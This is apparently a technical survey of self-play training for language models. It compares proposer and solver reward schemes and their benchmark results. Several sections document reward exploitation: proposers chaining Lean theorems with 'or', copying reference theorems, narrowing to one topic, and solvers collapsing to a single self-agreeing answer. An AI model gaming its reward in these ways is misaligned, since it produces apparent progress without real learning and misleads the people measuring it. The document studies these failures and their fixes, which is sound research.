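Under Absolute Zero's formula, a problem with the best pass rate, 0.26, earns an average reward of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across groups of eight attempts. Problems with pass rates of 0.13 and 0.45 both earn 0.54 on average, so they differ from the best problem by less than half that standard deviation. A proposer can learn from such noisy rewards over many problems, but only slowly, and self-play SWE-RL trained for just 150 steps.

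The solver may also tolerate a wide range of difficulties. Wei and colleagues note that problems that are too easy or too hard waste computation but do no harm, and that human-written data also contains them. The proposer's instructions had a clearer effect. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver improved the least. The solver improved the most when some prompts asked the proposer to remove large pieces of code and others asked it to undo past changes to the repository.

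In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's formula, 1 − s, with R-Zero's, expecting problems with a pass rate near one half to give stronger updates. Validation accuracy ended 2% lower. That difference is too small to show that the original formula is better, but it doesn't support a target of one half either.

### How the proposer changes during training

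To test whether the proposer writes harder problems over the run, Chae and colleagues collected 800 deduction problems from different points in it. Two fixed models, the 7-billion-parameter coding model before and after training, attempted each problem eight times. Later problems had lower pass rates and led to longer answers.

Self-play did not prevent entropy collapse. Entropy fell during training in both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, and it was consistently lower when the model solved problems than when it wrote them. Entropy stayed higher in a version of the smaller model that received no updates for its work as proposer. Chae and colleagues attribute the difference to the normal version's additional updates, since both roles update the same weights. The comparison can't show whether training the proposer reduces variety more than any other additional training would.

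Chae and colleagues also compared the trained models with the original ones on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem. With many attempts the original models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the original model's abilities limit self-play. The results are compatible with that conclusion, but the lack of a clear difference with many attempts can't establish it.

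### Labels instead of rewards

A proposer can also learn about difficulty from its prompt. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a formal specification, which states the permitted inputs and what the program must do with them. The solver writes the program and any steps needed to prove it correct. The tool Verus then checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests check only some.

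The solver, a 3-billion-parameter model, makes ten attempts at each specification. The trainer labels a specification easy if at least 80% of the attempts pass, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard if some pass but fewer than 20%, and impossible if none pass. It then shows the proposer 12 labeled examples, three of each kind, and asks for a new specification at a given level. The proposer receives no reward, and only its examples and their labels change, not its weights.

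Verus never accepts a program that violates its specification, but it sometimes fails to prove a correct one. GRPO would penalize such a program as a failure. Wilf and colleagues therefore train the solver only to imitate programs that passed, keeping at most one per specification.

Starting from 274 specifications, the method raised the solver's single-attempt success on a separate set of programming problems to 25.3%. Training on the original specifications alone gave 11.0%. On a second set, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. The next table gives averages over nine measures, three on the original specifications and six on the two separate sets:

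| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.3% |
| No difficulty labels in the prompt | 40.9% |
| Same examples in every prompt | 38.7% |
| Training on all programs, including those that failed | 27.9% |

Checking the solutions helped most, followed by varying the examples and then by adding difficulty labels. When the examples varied, the proposer produced about 2.5 times as many unique specifications.

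The labels gave only weak control over difficulty. Specifications that the proposer wrote as easy, medium and hard had average pass rates of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.36. Pass rates for the easy ones had a standard deviation of 0.47, close to 0.50, the largest possible for that average. The solver must therefore have passed nearly all of its attempts at some of these specifications and almost none at others. The proposer could shift the balance between these two groups but could not reliably write a specification of a chosen difficulty.

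Regular feedback still seemed useful. Single-attempt success on the original set was 21.0% when the proposer wrote all 1,000 new specifications at once and 42.3% when it wrote them in five rounds. Part of this gain probably came from training the solver again after each round and having it retry the older specifications.

### Rewarding an accurate prediction

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, reward the proposer for knowing how hard its problem is. In their method, self-aware RL, the proposer writes a program and predicts how often the solver will succeed in eight attempts. Apart from a point for correct formatting, its reward is

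1 − |actual pass rate − predicted pass rate|

A prediction of 5/8 followed by three successes in eight attempts earns 0.75. The instruction to write problems of medium difficulty appears only in the prompt. The reward tends to be slightly higher for very easy or very hard problems, because their pass rates are easier to predict. If a problem's true pass rate is 0.5, a perfect prediction earns 0.86 on average, since the number of successes varies by chance. A problem that the solver always gets right can earn 1.

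In the 200-step experiment, the solver's accuracy on the generated problems started high, then fell and settled near 0.6, so the proposer did not drift to the extremes of difficulty. The prediction score rose from 0.2 to over 0.6 in about 50 steps. A proposer that always predicted 4/8 would earn at least 0.5, which makes the rise less impressive. Because the first score was so low, part of the rise may come from the model learning what the prediction was supposed to mean.

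Zhang and colleagues also let the solver learn from a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, when all eight attempts failed and the problem looked unusually hard and unfamiliar. This happened on 157 of 12,800 problems, or 1.23%. They compared the results with their own run of Absolute Zero, using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.0% | 51.2% |
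| Absolute Zero | 22.3% | 53.0% |
| Self-aware RL without outside help | 28.0% | 53.3% |
| Self-aware RL | 32.3% | 53.9% |

Predicting difficulty seems to have helped in mathematics, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Absolute Zero gained only 1.3 points in this comparison, while Zhao and colleagues reported a gain of 7.7 with the same starting model, though they averaged the benchmarks differently. The benefit of outside help is also hard to measure precisely, because 2.5 of the 4.3 points it added in mathematics came from five more correct answers on a 40-question competition.

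### Writing long tasks by carrying them out

In a simulated house or a set of connected apps, a proposer may need to explore before it can propose tasks that are possible. The proposer in Explorer-Zero, published in October 2026, therefore explores the environment first, then states a task and carries it out. It marks subtasks along the way, and the trainer saves the state of the environment at each one and at the end. The verifier uses the final state as its reference, and reaching that state also shows that the task can be done.

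The proposer earns nothing for an invalid task. For a valid one, its reward is

1 − |2s − 1| + (a bonus for each subtask) + (a bonus for each kind of action used)

The difficulty term is R-Zero's formula in another form. The solver's reward is 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise the fraction of subtasks it completed. A failed attempt that completes two of three subtasks earns 0.67. GRPO can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as some attempts complete more subtasks than others. But an attempt that completes every subtask still earns 1 even if it misses the final state.

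Liu and colleagues compared the method with R-Zero, with Self-Challenging Agents, whose proposer does not learn, and with training on human-written tasks. The first two rows of results come from 4-billion-parameter models and the third from a 30-billion-parameter model:

| Environment | R-Zero | Self-Challenging | Explorer-Zero | Human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 24.3% | 66.4% | 85.1% | 95.7% |
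| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 24.8% | 35.7% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| AppWorld (tasks across apps) | 47.3% | 51.9% | 59.7% | 62.7% |

Training on human-written tasks after Explorer-Zero gave better results than training on human-written tasks alone, reaching 69.2% on AppWorld, but it also used 200 more training steps.

Exploration and subtasks both made a large difference. On AppWorld, the success rate was 29.5% when the proposer wrote tasks without exploring. Exploration raised it to 45.8%, and subtasks raised it to 59.7%. By the end of training, 22% of the solver's attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% in the version without subtasks. These tests don't separate the benefit of partial credit from that of better-structured tasks. They also leave the difficulty term unchanged, so they don't show how much rewarding a pass rate near one half contributed.

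## How can a proposer score well with problems that teach little?

A proposer can make problems hard in ways unrelated to what the solver needs to learn. If two of eight attempts pass, a reward based only on the pass rate is the same whether the difficulty comes from a new idea or from a long, convoluted problem statement. Problems with wrong or ambiguous answers can also earn a high reward, but even when the verifier grades every attempt accurately, the proposer can keep producing hard problems that teach the solver almost nothing.

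Most remedies add other information to the reward, such as a set of target problems or a person's judgment of what makes a good problem. They usually improve results by a few percentage points, and one created a new exploit.

### Theorems chained with "or"

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose compiler checks every step of a proof. They took 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level, and counted how many of them a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, could prove at least once over a very long run. Each round of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, works as follows:

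1. For each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The trainer updates the solver and the proposer. The Guide stays fixed.

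For a problem with pass rate s, the difficulty part of the proposer's reward is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, but it also drops to 0 if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The trainer multiplies this part by the Guide's score.

Without the Guide's score, the proposer learned to write theorems whose conclusions are chains of alternatives, such as "A or B or C". More than 80% of its theorems came to have such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' levels.

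A simplified example shows how such theorems can get a high reward. A proof of "A or B or C or D" needs to establish only one of the four parts. Suppose that only one part is provable, that its proof is easy, and that the solver picks a part at random. The pass rate is then 0.25. Leaving aside the rule about the highest 30%, this is almost exactly the rate that gets the most reward, but the solver mostly practices guessing which part to try.

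The collapse came late, about 4 million attempts into the run, when the unguided proposer began to write many more theorems of usable difficulty than the guided one. Judged by pass rates alone, the unguided proposer was improving, but the solver did not prove more of the targets as a result. Bailey and colleagues think earlier studies missed this problem because they used shorter runs.

### The Guide and the targets

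The Guide had only a small effect on the final result. Bailey and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the number of targets proved so far, and estimated final solve rates of 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. When they refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the estimate varied by 1.1%. If both estimates are uncertain by about that much, the 1.6-point difference between them is itself uncertain by about 1.6 points. Refitting also can't show how much a second run would differ from the first. The guided version had proved more targets at every point in training, which is better evidence for the Guide.

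The unguided version still clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on the targets. The full method's fitted final rate was 7% above the baseline's, and the unguided version kept well over half of that lead.

Showing the proposer the targets mattered more. In another version without the Guide, the proposer wrote theorems from a fixed prompt that did not include the targets. It produced many theorems that were hard for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than with plain reinforcement learning. Both unguided versions used the same difficulty reward, so the difference must come from what the proposer read.

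Bailey and colleagues also tried a frozen proposer, which can't learn to exploit the reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a similar fixed proposer. The frozen version beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than both trained versions that saw the targets. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer could write, so fewer of the new ones were useful. Over a long run, the difficulty reward was worth having even though the proposer learned to exploit it.

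With the Guide, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which by then had attempted each target about 1,600 times. A fairer test uses the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning had not proved after 4 million attempts. Self-play proved almost 10% of them, though it used twice as many attempts.

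It is less clear that the new theorems helped in the intended way. As the solver got closer to its first proof of a target, more of the theorems written for that target became suitable for training. This would happen if the theorems were useful stepping stones, but also if the solver's general progress made both the target and the simpler related theorems easier.

The Guide's judgment depends partly on human review. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and told the Guide to mark down the flaws they found. The final rubric gives up to five points for relevance, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. A theorem scores zero if its conclusion is a chain of unrelated alternatives. That rule covers an exploit people had already seen, and catching a new kind of useless theorem might require another round of reading. Bailey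 and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems.

### A solver with too little variety

A proposer can also fail because the solver's attempts become too similar. Bailey and colleagues replaced their solver's training method with CISPO, which is similar to GRPO. The solver's entropy quickly collapsed, and pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, so the proposer stopped improving. The fitted final solve rate was essentially the same as with CISPO and no proposer.

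Bailey and colleagues' own method trains the solver only on correct proofs of theorems with pass rates of at most 0.5. It kept entropy stable during self-play, although entropy fell slowly when the solver trained on the targets alone. A steady supply of new theorems seems to have helped keep the solver's attempts varied, which gave the proposer useful rewards. They suggest that trainers who want to use CISPO add an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

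A collapse in the solver's entropy is easier to notice than the chained theorems because the proposer stops earning reward. Chaining theorems exploits the difficulty reward, so the number of apparently useful problems goes up.

### Why equal pass rates can hide unequal value

The argument for medium difficulty concerns the size of the solver's update. Whether that update helps with other problems also depends on its direction. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a new problem and g_ref the gradient of its loss on the target problems. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the loss on the targets by about

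η × (length of g) × (length of g_ref) × cos(angle between g and g_ref)

The pass rate affects the length of an update but not its angle to the target gradient. Suppose three problems have a pass rate of 0.25 and gradients of equal length. Training on a problem whose gradient is at 60 degrees to the target gradient (cosine 0.5) improves performance on the targets. At 90 degrees (cosine 0), training leaves that performance about the same, and at more than 90 degrees it makes it worse. A difficulty reward is the same for all three problems because their pass rates are equal.

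Counting how many problems the solver can solve has a similar weakness. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network. Two theorems can be neighbors only if every prover of a given type has similar pass rates on them. Training starts from theorems with known proofs. In each round, the proposer moves from a known theorem to a random neighbor, and the trainer keeps the neighbor if the prover's pass rate is high enough for it to find a proof in a reasonable number of attempts. The prover then trains on the new set.

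Chen and Li prove that this loop makes the number of provable theorems grow exponentially if the network is infinite and well connected. To check the connections, take any finite set of theorems and add up the number of neighbors that each one has. The number of links leading out of the set must be at least 1/κ of that total, where κ is the same constant for every set. If the prover fails to learn at most a fraction ε of its training theorems, the guaranteed number of provable theorems grows in each round by a factor of

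((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the factor is 1.18, so the guaranteed number doubles about every four rounds. Growth is guaranteed only when the training error ε is low enough, which for κ = 2 means below 0.125.

The new theorems may still all be variations on one idea. Chen and Li give an example of neighboring theorems in which the prover must find the exponent z for which g^z equals a given element h of a group. Multiplying h by g raises the answer by exactly 1, so a prover that can solve one of these problems can easily solve the next. A proposer could move along this chain and collect theorem after theorem without needing a new idea. (The chain is too thinly connected for the exponential guarantee, but a well-connected network could also contain endless variations, such as longer and longer arithmetic problems.)

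Chen and Li therefore propose a second goal: maximizing the number of theorems within a few steps of one the prover can prove. A prover that knows six theorems in two separate clusters can reach more new ones than a prover that knows six in a single cluster. Their improved proposer spreads its choices over neighbors that lead to different parts of the network. This requires a procedure that lists each theorem's neighbors. The theory assumes one exists, so the knowledge of which theorems are related comes from outside the training loop.

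### The right difficulty on one topic

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, show how a proposer can meet a difficulty target by narrowing the range of problems it writes. Their method, PROPEL, aims for problems that the solver gets right in one to three of eight attempts. While the proposer trains, a frozen copy of it reads each new problem, and a small classifier uses the copy's internal activations to predict whether the problem meets this target. The solver attempts problems only beforehand, to label the classifier's training data.

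Wolf and colleagues tested PROPEL on problems about short Python programs, using a solver with 3 billion parameters. The share of generated problems in the band, measured with real attempts by the solver, rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. A proposer trained with the solver's actual results reached only 14.0%, although it used 53,664 attempts and PROPEL used 22,592. The classifier may have worked better because its score is continuous, whereas the actual result is a yes or a no.

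After training, about 74% of PROPEL's problems were about sorting, whereas the most common topic before training had accounted for 32%. More problems did fall in the band when the solver attempted them, so the proposer was not only exploiting the classifier's errors by narrowing its topics. But four fifths of the new problems were still outside the band, and the classifier was only 65% accurate on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%. The classifier probably also overrated sorting problems.

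Using the lower of two classifiers' scores reduced the narrowing. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, it cut the share of problems on the most common topic from 67% to 54%, but it also cut the share in the difficulty band from 12.6% to 9.8%, compared with 5.3% before training. Training with a single classifier doesn't always narrow the topics. For mathematics problems written for the same solver, it reduced the most common topic's share from 61% to 52%.

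PROPEL reduces the compute needed to estimate difficulty but adds no information about what is worth learning. The solver also stayed fixed in these experiments, so they can't show whether training on the new problems would have improved the solver.

### Problems that only look different

Whether a penalty for repetition prevents this narrowing depends on how the trainer measures repetition. R-Zero compares the wording of the questions in each batch and penalizes groups of similar ones. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that this penalty fell during training while repetition increased. The proposer could avoid the penalty by returning to questions from earlier batches, or by turning a problem about chickens and rabbits into the same problem about cars and motorcycles.

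GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. It judged 71% of R-Zero's questions to be duplicates at first and 84% later. The increase is more informative than the levels, which are probably too high because GPT-4o was instructed to count any two problems that used the same technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt.

R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks also rose and then fell. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 42.6% before training to 49.1% after three rounds, then fell to 42.9% after five. The decline was much smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 49.2% to a peak of 54.7% and ended at 53.1%.

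R-Diverse makes two changes to the penalty:

- It keeps a memory of questions from all earlier rounds and penalizes similarity to any of them. The solver also trains on some of the old questions again.
- It compares solution methods instead of wording. A 7-billion-parameter coding model turns each question into a short program that would solve it, and another model measures how similar the programs are.

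The 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% after five rounds, compared with 49.6% without the memory and 50.5% without the comparison of methods. The pass rate on the new questions stayed close to one half, so the added variety did not disrupt the control of difficulty.

R-Zero also treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so wrong answers could have contributed to its decline. But R-Diverse uses the same kind of answers and kept improving, which suggests that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline. The two extra models add a better, external measure of similarity. They don't show which topics are useful, so a new topic that teaches nothing would avoid the penalty as easily as a valuable one.

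### Rewarding measured progress

The most direct remedy is to reward the proposer for how much the solver improves. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do this for problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. Their method, SOAR, repeats four steps:

1. The proposer writes several sets of 64 problems, with answers.
2. Copies of the solver train on each set for ten steps.
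3. The copies attempt 64 of the hard problems. The reward for the set is their average accuracy minus the solver's accuracy before the ten steps.
4. The trainer discards the copies and updates the proposer. If recent rewards have been high enough, it keeps a solver that trained on the best set as the new starting point.

The proposer never sees the hard problems, so it can't take the simplest shortcut, which would be to copy them into the training set. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains models to tutor, reports a related difficulty: whether a reward for learning favors teaching over simply telling depends on how the trainer measures learning.

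With SOAR's best questions added to the training data, the solver solved about 19% of held-out hard MATH problems at least once in 32 attempts. When trained on hard problems alone, it solved 9.6%, and using groups four times as large added only 2.8 points. On HARP, SOAR's gain was 4.2 points.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained three proposers to write problems of moderate difficulty, using a learnability reward. Solvers that trained on questions from one of the three made little or no progress on any of the three test collections. The learnability proposers also wrote much less varied questions. The effective number of different concepts in 128 questions, a standard measure of diversity, was 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained proposer and 32.0 to 34.7 for proposers trained with SOAR.

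In this comparison, the proposers wrote the answers as well as the questions, so the verifier was not necessarily sound. But wrong answers don't explain why the learnability proposers' questions taught less, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 55% of their answers to be correct, compared with only 32.8% in SOAR's best sets. SOAR's questions taught more, probably because they were more varied.

SOAR's reward is hard to exploit because it comes from reference answers to real problems, but it is coarse and takes a lot of compute. One extra correct answer in 64 changes a copy's accuracy by 1.6 points, while the threshold for keeping an improved solver is an average gain of one point. Every problem in a set receives the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which of the 64 helped.

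### Comparing gradients

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates progress without training copies of the solver. It rewards each problem by the cosine in the formula above, calculated from a verified solution to that problem and solutions to a set of reference problems. The trainer recalculates both gradients as the solver changes. The method uses the pass rate only as a filter, since a problem needs at least one success and one failure to earn this reward.

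If the reward used the whole product instead of the cosine, a proposer could raise its reward with problems that produce large gradients in a poor direction. With one run of each version, the cosine gave 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, while the product gave 56.0% and 45.2%.

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's training loop and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. All the training problems were about programs, but the reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The table shows average accuracy on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks:

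| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (only the solver trains) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Rewarding the proposer for gradient alignment rather than difficulty raised average scores over three runs by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics gain is less certain, because scores varied so much between runs that the gain is only about one and a half times its standard error. The mathematics score was about the same with no proposer reward as with the difficulty reward, but the no-reward score comes from a single run.

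The gradients also take extra computation. A full run took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both had used about 69 GPU-hours, gradient alignment, with its 32 outside solutions, led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, which is less than its lead in the final scores.

*CompassPlay* also compares against SOAR. Twenty steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours because each step needed 16 short training runs. The solver scored lower than before training, at 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics. The test used a reimplementation that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so these lower scores are weak evidence against SOAR itself.

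### Copying the reference

In a second experiment, CompassPlay used the same 3,323 Lean theorems as Bailey and colleagues but had no outside solutions to compare with. The proposer read a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and the solver's proof of the first theorem supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match that gradient is to write the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of the ones the proposer had read. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% were identical except for names and spacing. With the difficulty reward, near-copies fell below 1% by round 40.

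The fix was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor, which falls to zero as the wording of the new theorem approaches that of the old one. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onward. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It reached the difficulty reward's final total after 93 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method had only one run, and the lead of 21 theorems is less than 1% of the targets.

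Copying seems to have wasted training more than it harmed the solver. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, gradient alignment was about 3 targets ahead of the difficulty reward without the novelty factor and about 14 ahead with it. Novelty alone was about 8 targets behind the difficulty reward. The novelty factor compares only wording, as R-Zero's penalty does, so it could miss a theorem that is worded differently but has the same proof.

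## What happens when the model's own answers decide what is correct?

Accuracy usually rises at first, because the answer that most attempts agree on is right more often than a single attempt. But training also reinforces any mistake that most attempts share, and a long run can end with the model giving the same answer to every problem. Without a reference answer from outside the model, p-hat measures how often the model's attempts agree, which can rise even when accuracy doesn't.

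### The loop in R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train a proposer and a solver on mathematics questions that have no reference answers. Both start as copies of one model but, unlike the two roles in Absolute Zero, they have separate weights. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the trainer treats as correct. If a share p-hat of the attempts match it, the proposer earns 1 − 2|p-hat − 1/2|, minus a penalty for repetition. The proposer trains on this reward for five steps.
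2. The proposer writes 8,000 new questions. The trainer keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten attempts match the pseudo-label.
3. The solver trains on these questions with GRPO for 15 steps. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of about seven points in mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter version gained 5.1, and two models built on Llama gained 2.1 and 2.7. When an untrained proposer wrote the questions, the smaller Qwen solver still achieved about a third of its gain and the larger one about two thirds, so those shares of the improvement did not depend on the difficulty reward.

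The filter in the second stage had a larger effect outside mathematics. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% on general reasoning, compared with 26.3% before training and 31.2% with the full method. Huang and colleagues suggest that the filter also removes ambiguous questions, because the solver gives inconsistent answers to them.

Several other methods also treat the model's majority answer as correct. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) does this and rewards questions of intermediate difficulty. Two methods from September 2026, *Learning What to Practice* and *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, still use R-Zero's reward formula, though the second uses it to choose between sets of questions and does not train a proposer.

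### A mistake that confirms itself

Suppose the solver has to count the primes below 100 and treats 1 as a prime in six of eight attempts. Those six attempts give 26, and the other two give the correct answer, 25. The table compares what happens when a verifier knows the answer with what happens when the majority decides it:

| | Verifier knows the answer is 25 | Majority makes the answer 26 |
|---|---|---|
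| Measured pass rate | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| GRPO advantage of each attempt that gives 25 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| GRPO advantage of each attempt that gives 26 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Proposer's reward under R-Zero's formula | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's reward under Absolute Zero's formula | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The majority label exactly reverses the update and makes the problem look fairly easy, although the model usually gets it wrong. R-Zero's formula is symmetric around one half, so the proposer's reward is the same for an agreement of 0.75 as for the true pass rate of 0.25 and doesn't reflect the mistake. The filter also keeps the problem, because 0.75 is just within the distance from one half that R-Zero allows.

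Training on this problem makes 26 more common. Once all eight attempts give 26, the measured pass rate is 1 and the problem looks mastered. The group then gives no training signal, so further attempts at the problem can't correct the mistake. With a verifier, eight answers of 26 would also give no training signal, but the recorded pass rate would be 0.

Voting still helps on average when the model is right often enough. If each attempt is correct with probability 0.6 and there is only one competing answer, a vote among eight attempts (with ties broken at random) picks the correct answer 71% of the time. With a probability of 0.25, that falls to 7%. Real problems usually have many possible wrong answers, and if the wrong attempts are spread among them, the correct answer can win with far less than half of the votes.

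R-Zero's difficulty target tends to lower the quality of its labels. The proposer is rewarded most for questions on which only half of the attempts agree, but majority-vote labels are generally more reliable when nearly all attempts agree.

### How the labels change over the rounds

Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. The questions also seem to have become harder, because the solver from the end of the first round answered 59% of the first sample correctly and 47% of the third.

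A second check used Gemini as the reference and found that only 71.0% of the labels were correct in the first round and 48.8% in the third. Sampling error can't easily explain a gap of 14 points in the third round, so at least one of the reference models probably made many mistakes, unless the samples differed in some other way. The decline is better established than the level. The table shows the second check next to the solver's average accuracy in mathematics:

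| Rounds of training | 0.6B model: accuracy | Correct labels | 1.7B model: accuracy | Correct labels | 4B model: accuracy | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | – | 32.7% | – | 42.6% | – |
| 1 | 27.4% | 70.6% | 39.2% | 69.4% | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 53.4% | 39.2% | 55.2% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.1% | 50.8% | 37.0% | 52.2% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% | 45.2% | 46.5% | 42.2% |

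Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause of the later decline, because the smallest model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the largest kept improving until only 48.8% were. This comparison overstates the difference, because the smallest model's first decline was only 0.2 points. Its first clear drop came in the third round, when about half of its labels were correct. Still, the labels got worse at nearly the same rate for all three models, and the largest one began to decline clearly a round later, so label accuracy alone doesn't determine when the decline begins. R-Diverse's results suggest that repetitive questions probably contributed too.

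Using one model to both write and solve the questions made the labels worse. In that version, the share of correct labels fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, and the solver's accuracy peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### One answer to every problem

In R-Zero, the questions and the labels change together. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied the labels separately in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using human-written problems with the answers hidden from the trainer. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each of 16 problems 32 times, and the majority answer to each problem became its label for that step.

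At first, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate tests, whichever of three datasets it trained on. With 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 older AIME problems, peak accuracy matched that of a model trained with the true answers. With the harder DAPO dataset of 17,398 problems, it reached about three quarters of that level.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the agreement between attempts rose suddenly. The model had begun to write nearly random text and then give a final answer that was almost the same whatever the question. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

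Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question is an optimal solution to the training objective. A model that always answers 1 agrees with itself every time, so it earns the full reward on every problem. Its measured pass rate is also 100%, which would normally mean that it had mastered the dataset.

They tested three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They took majority answers from the untrained model and kept these labels fixed. Training was then stable and reached similar accuracy.
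- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by true pass rate or by how often the untrained model's attempts agreed. The model did not collapse in three passes, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained with true answers on the whole dataset.
- They stopped training at the peak. A validation set of 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems with true answers, was enough to find it.

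Wrong labels alone do not cause the collapse, since many of the fixed labels, which were the untrained model's majority answers, must also have been wrong. Fixed labels don't change when the model does, so a model that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only on the problems whose label is 1.

Fixed labels still contain the untrained model's shared mistakes. *Self-Harmony* (2025) tries to find some of them by having the model rephrase each problem and answer both versions. It scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its vote shares on the two versions, which is low if either share is low. Suppose 26 gets 75% of the votes on the original primes problem and 20% on the rephrased one, while 25 gets 25% and 60%. The ordinary average favors 26, by 0.475 to 0.425, but the harmonic mean favors 25, by 0.35 to 0.32. Training Qwen3-1.7B with this method on the MATH500 test problems, without their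 answers, raised its accuracy from 42.7% to 69.6%, compared with 71.8% for training with the true answers. The method can't detect a mistake if the same wrong answer gets the most votes on both versions.

### Deciding which problems to admit

Another possible safeguard is an admission gate, a check that decides whether a generated problem may enter the training pool. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that this gate matters more for stability than the rewards do. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, in both roles, on problems that ask what a short Python program will print. They varied three parts of the loop:

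- **The gate.** When it is on, a program must run without failing and give the same output twice. When it is off, every response that the trainer can parse enters the pool.
- **The solver's reward.** The solver earns 1 for matching Python's output or, in the other version, the share of its 16 attempts that give the same answer. (In the primes example, this share leads to the same advantages as a majority vote.)
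- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts. The trainer measures that pass rate against Python's output or against the output that the proposer itself claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. The table shows accuracy after training for the seven combinations they tested. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

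| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
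| Own claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

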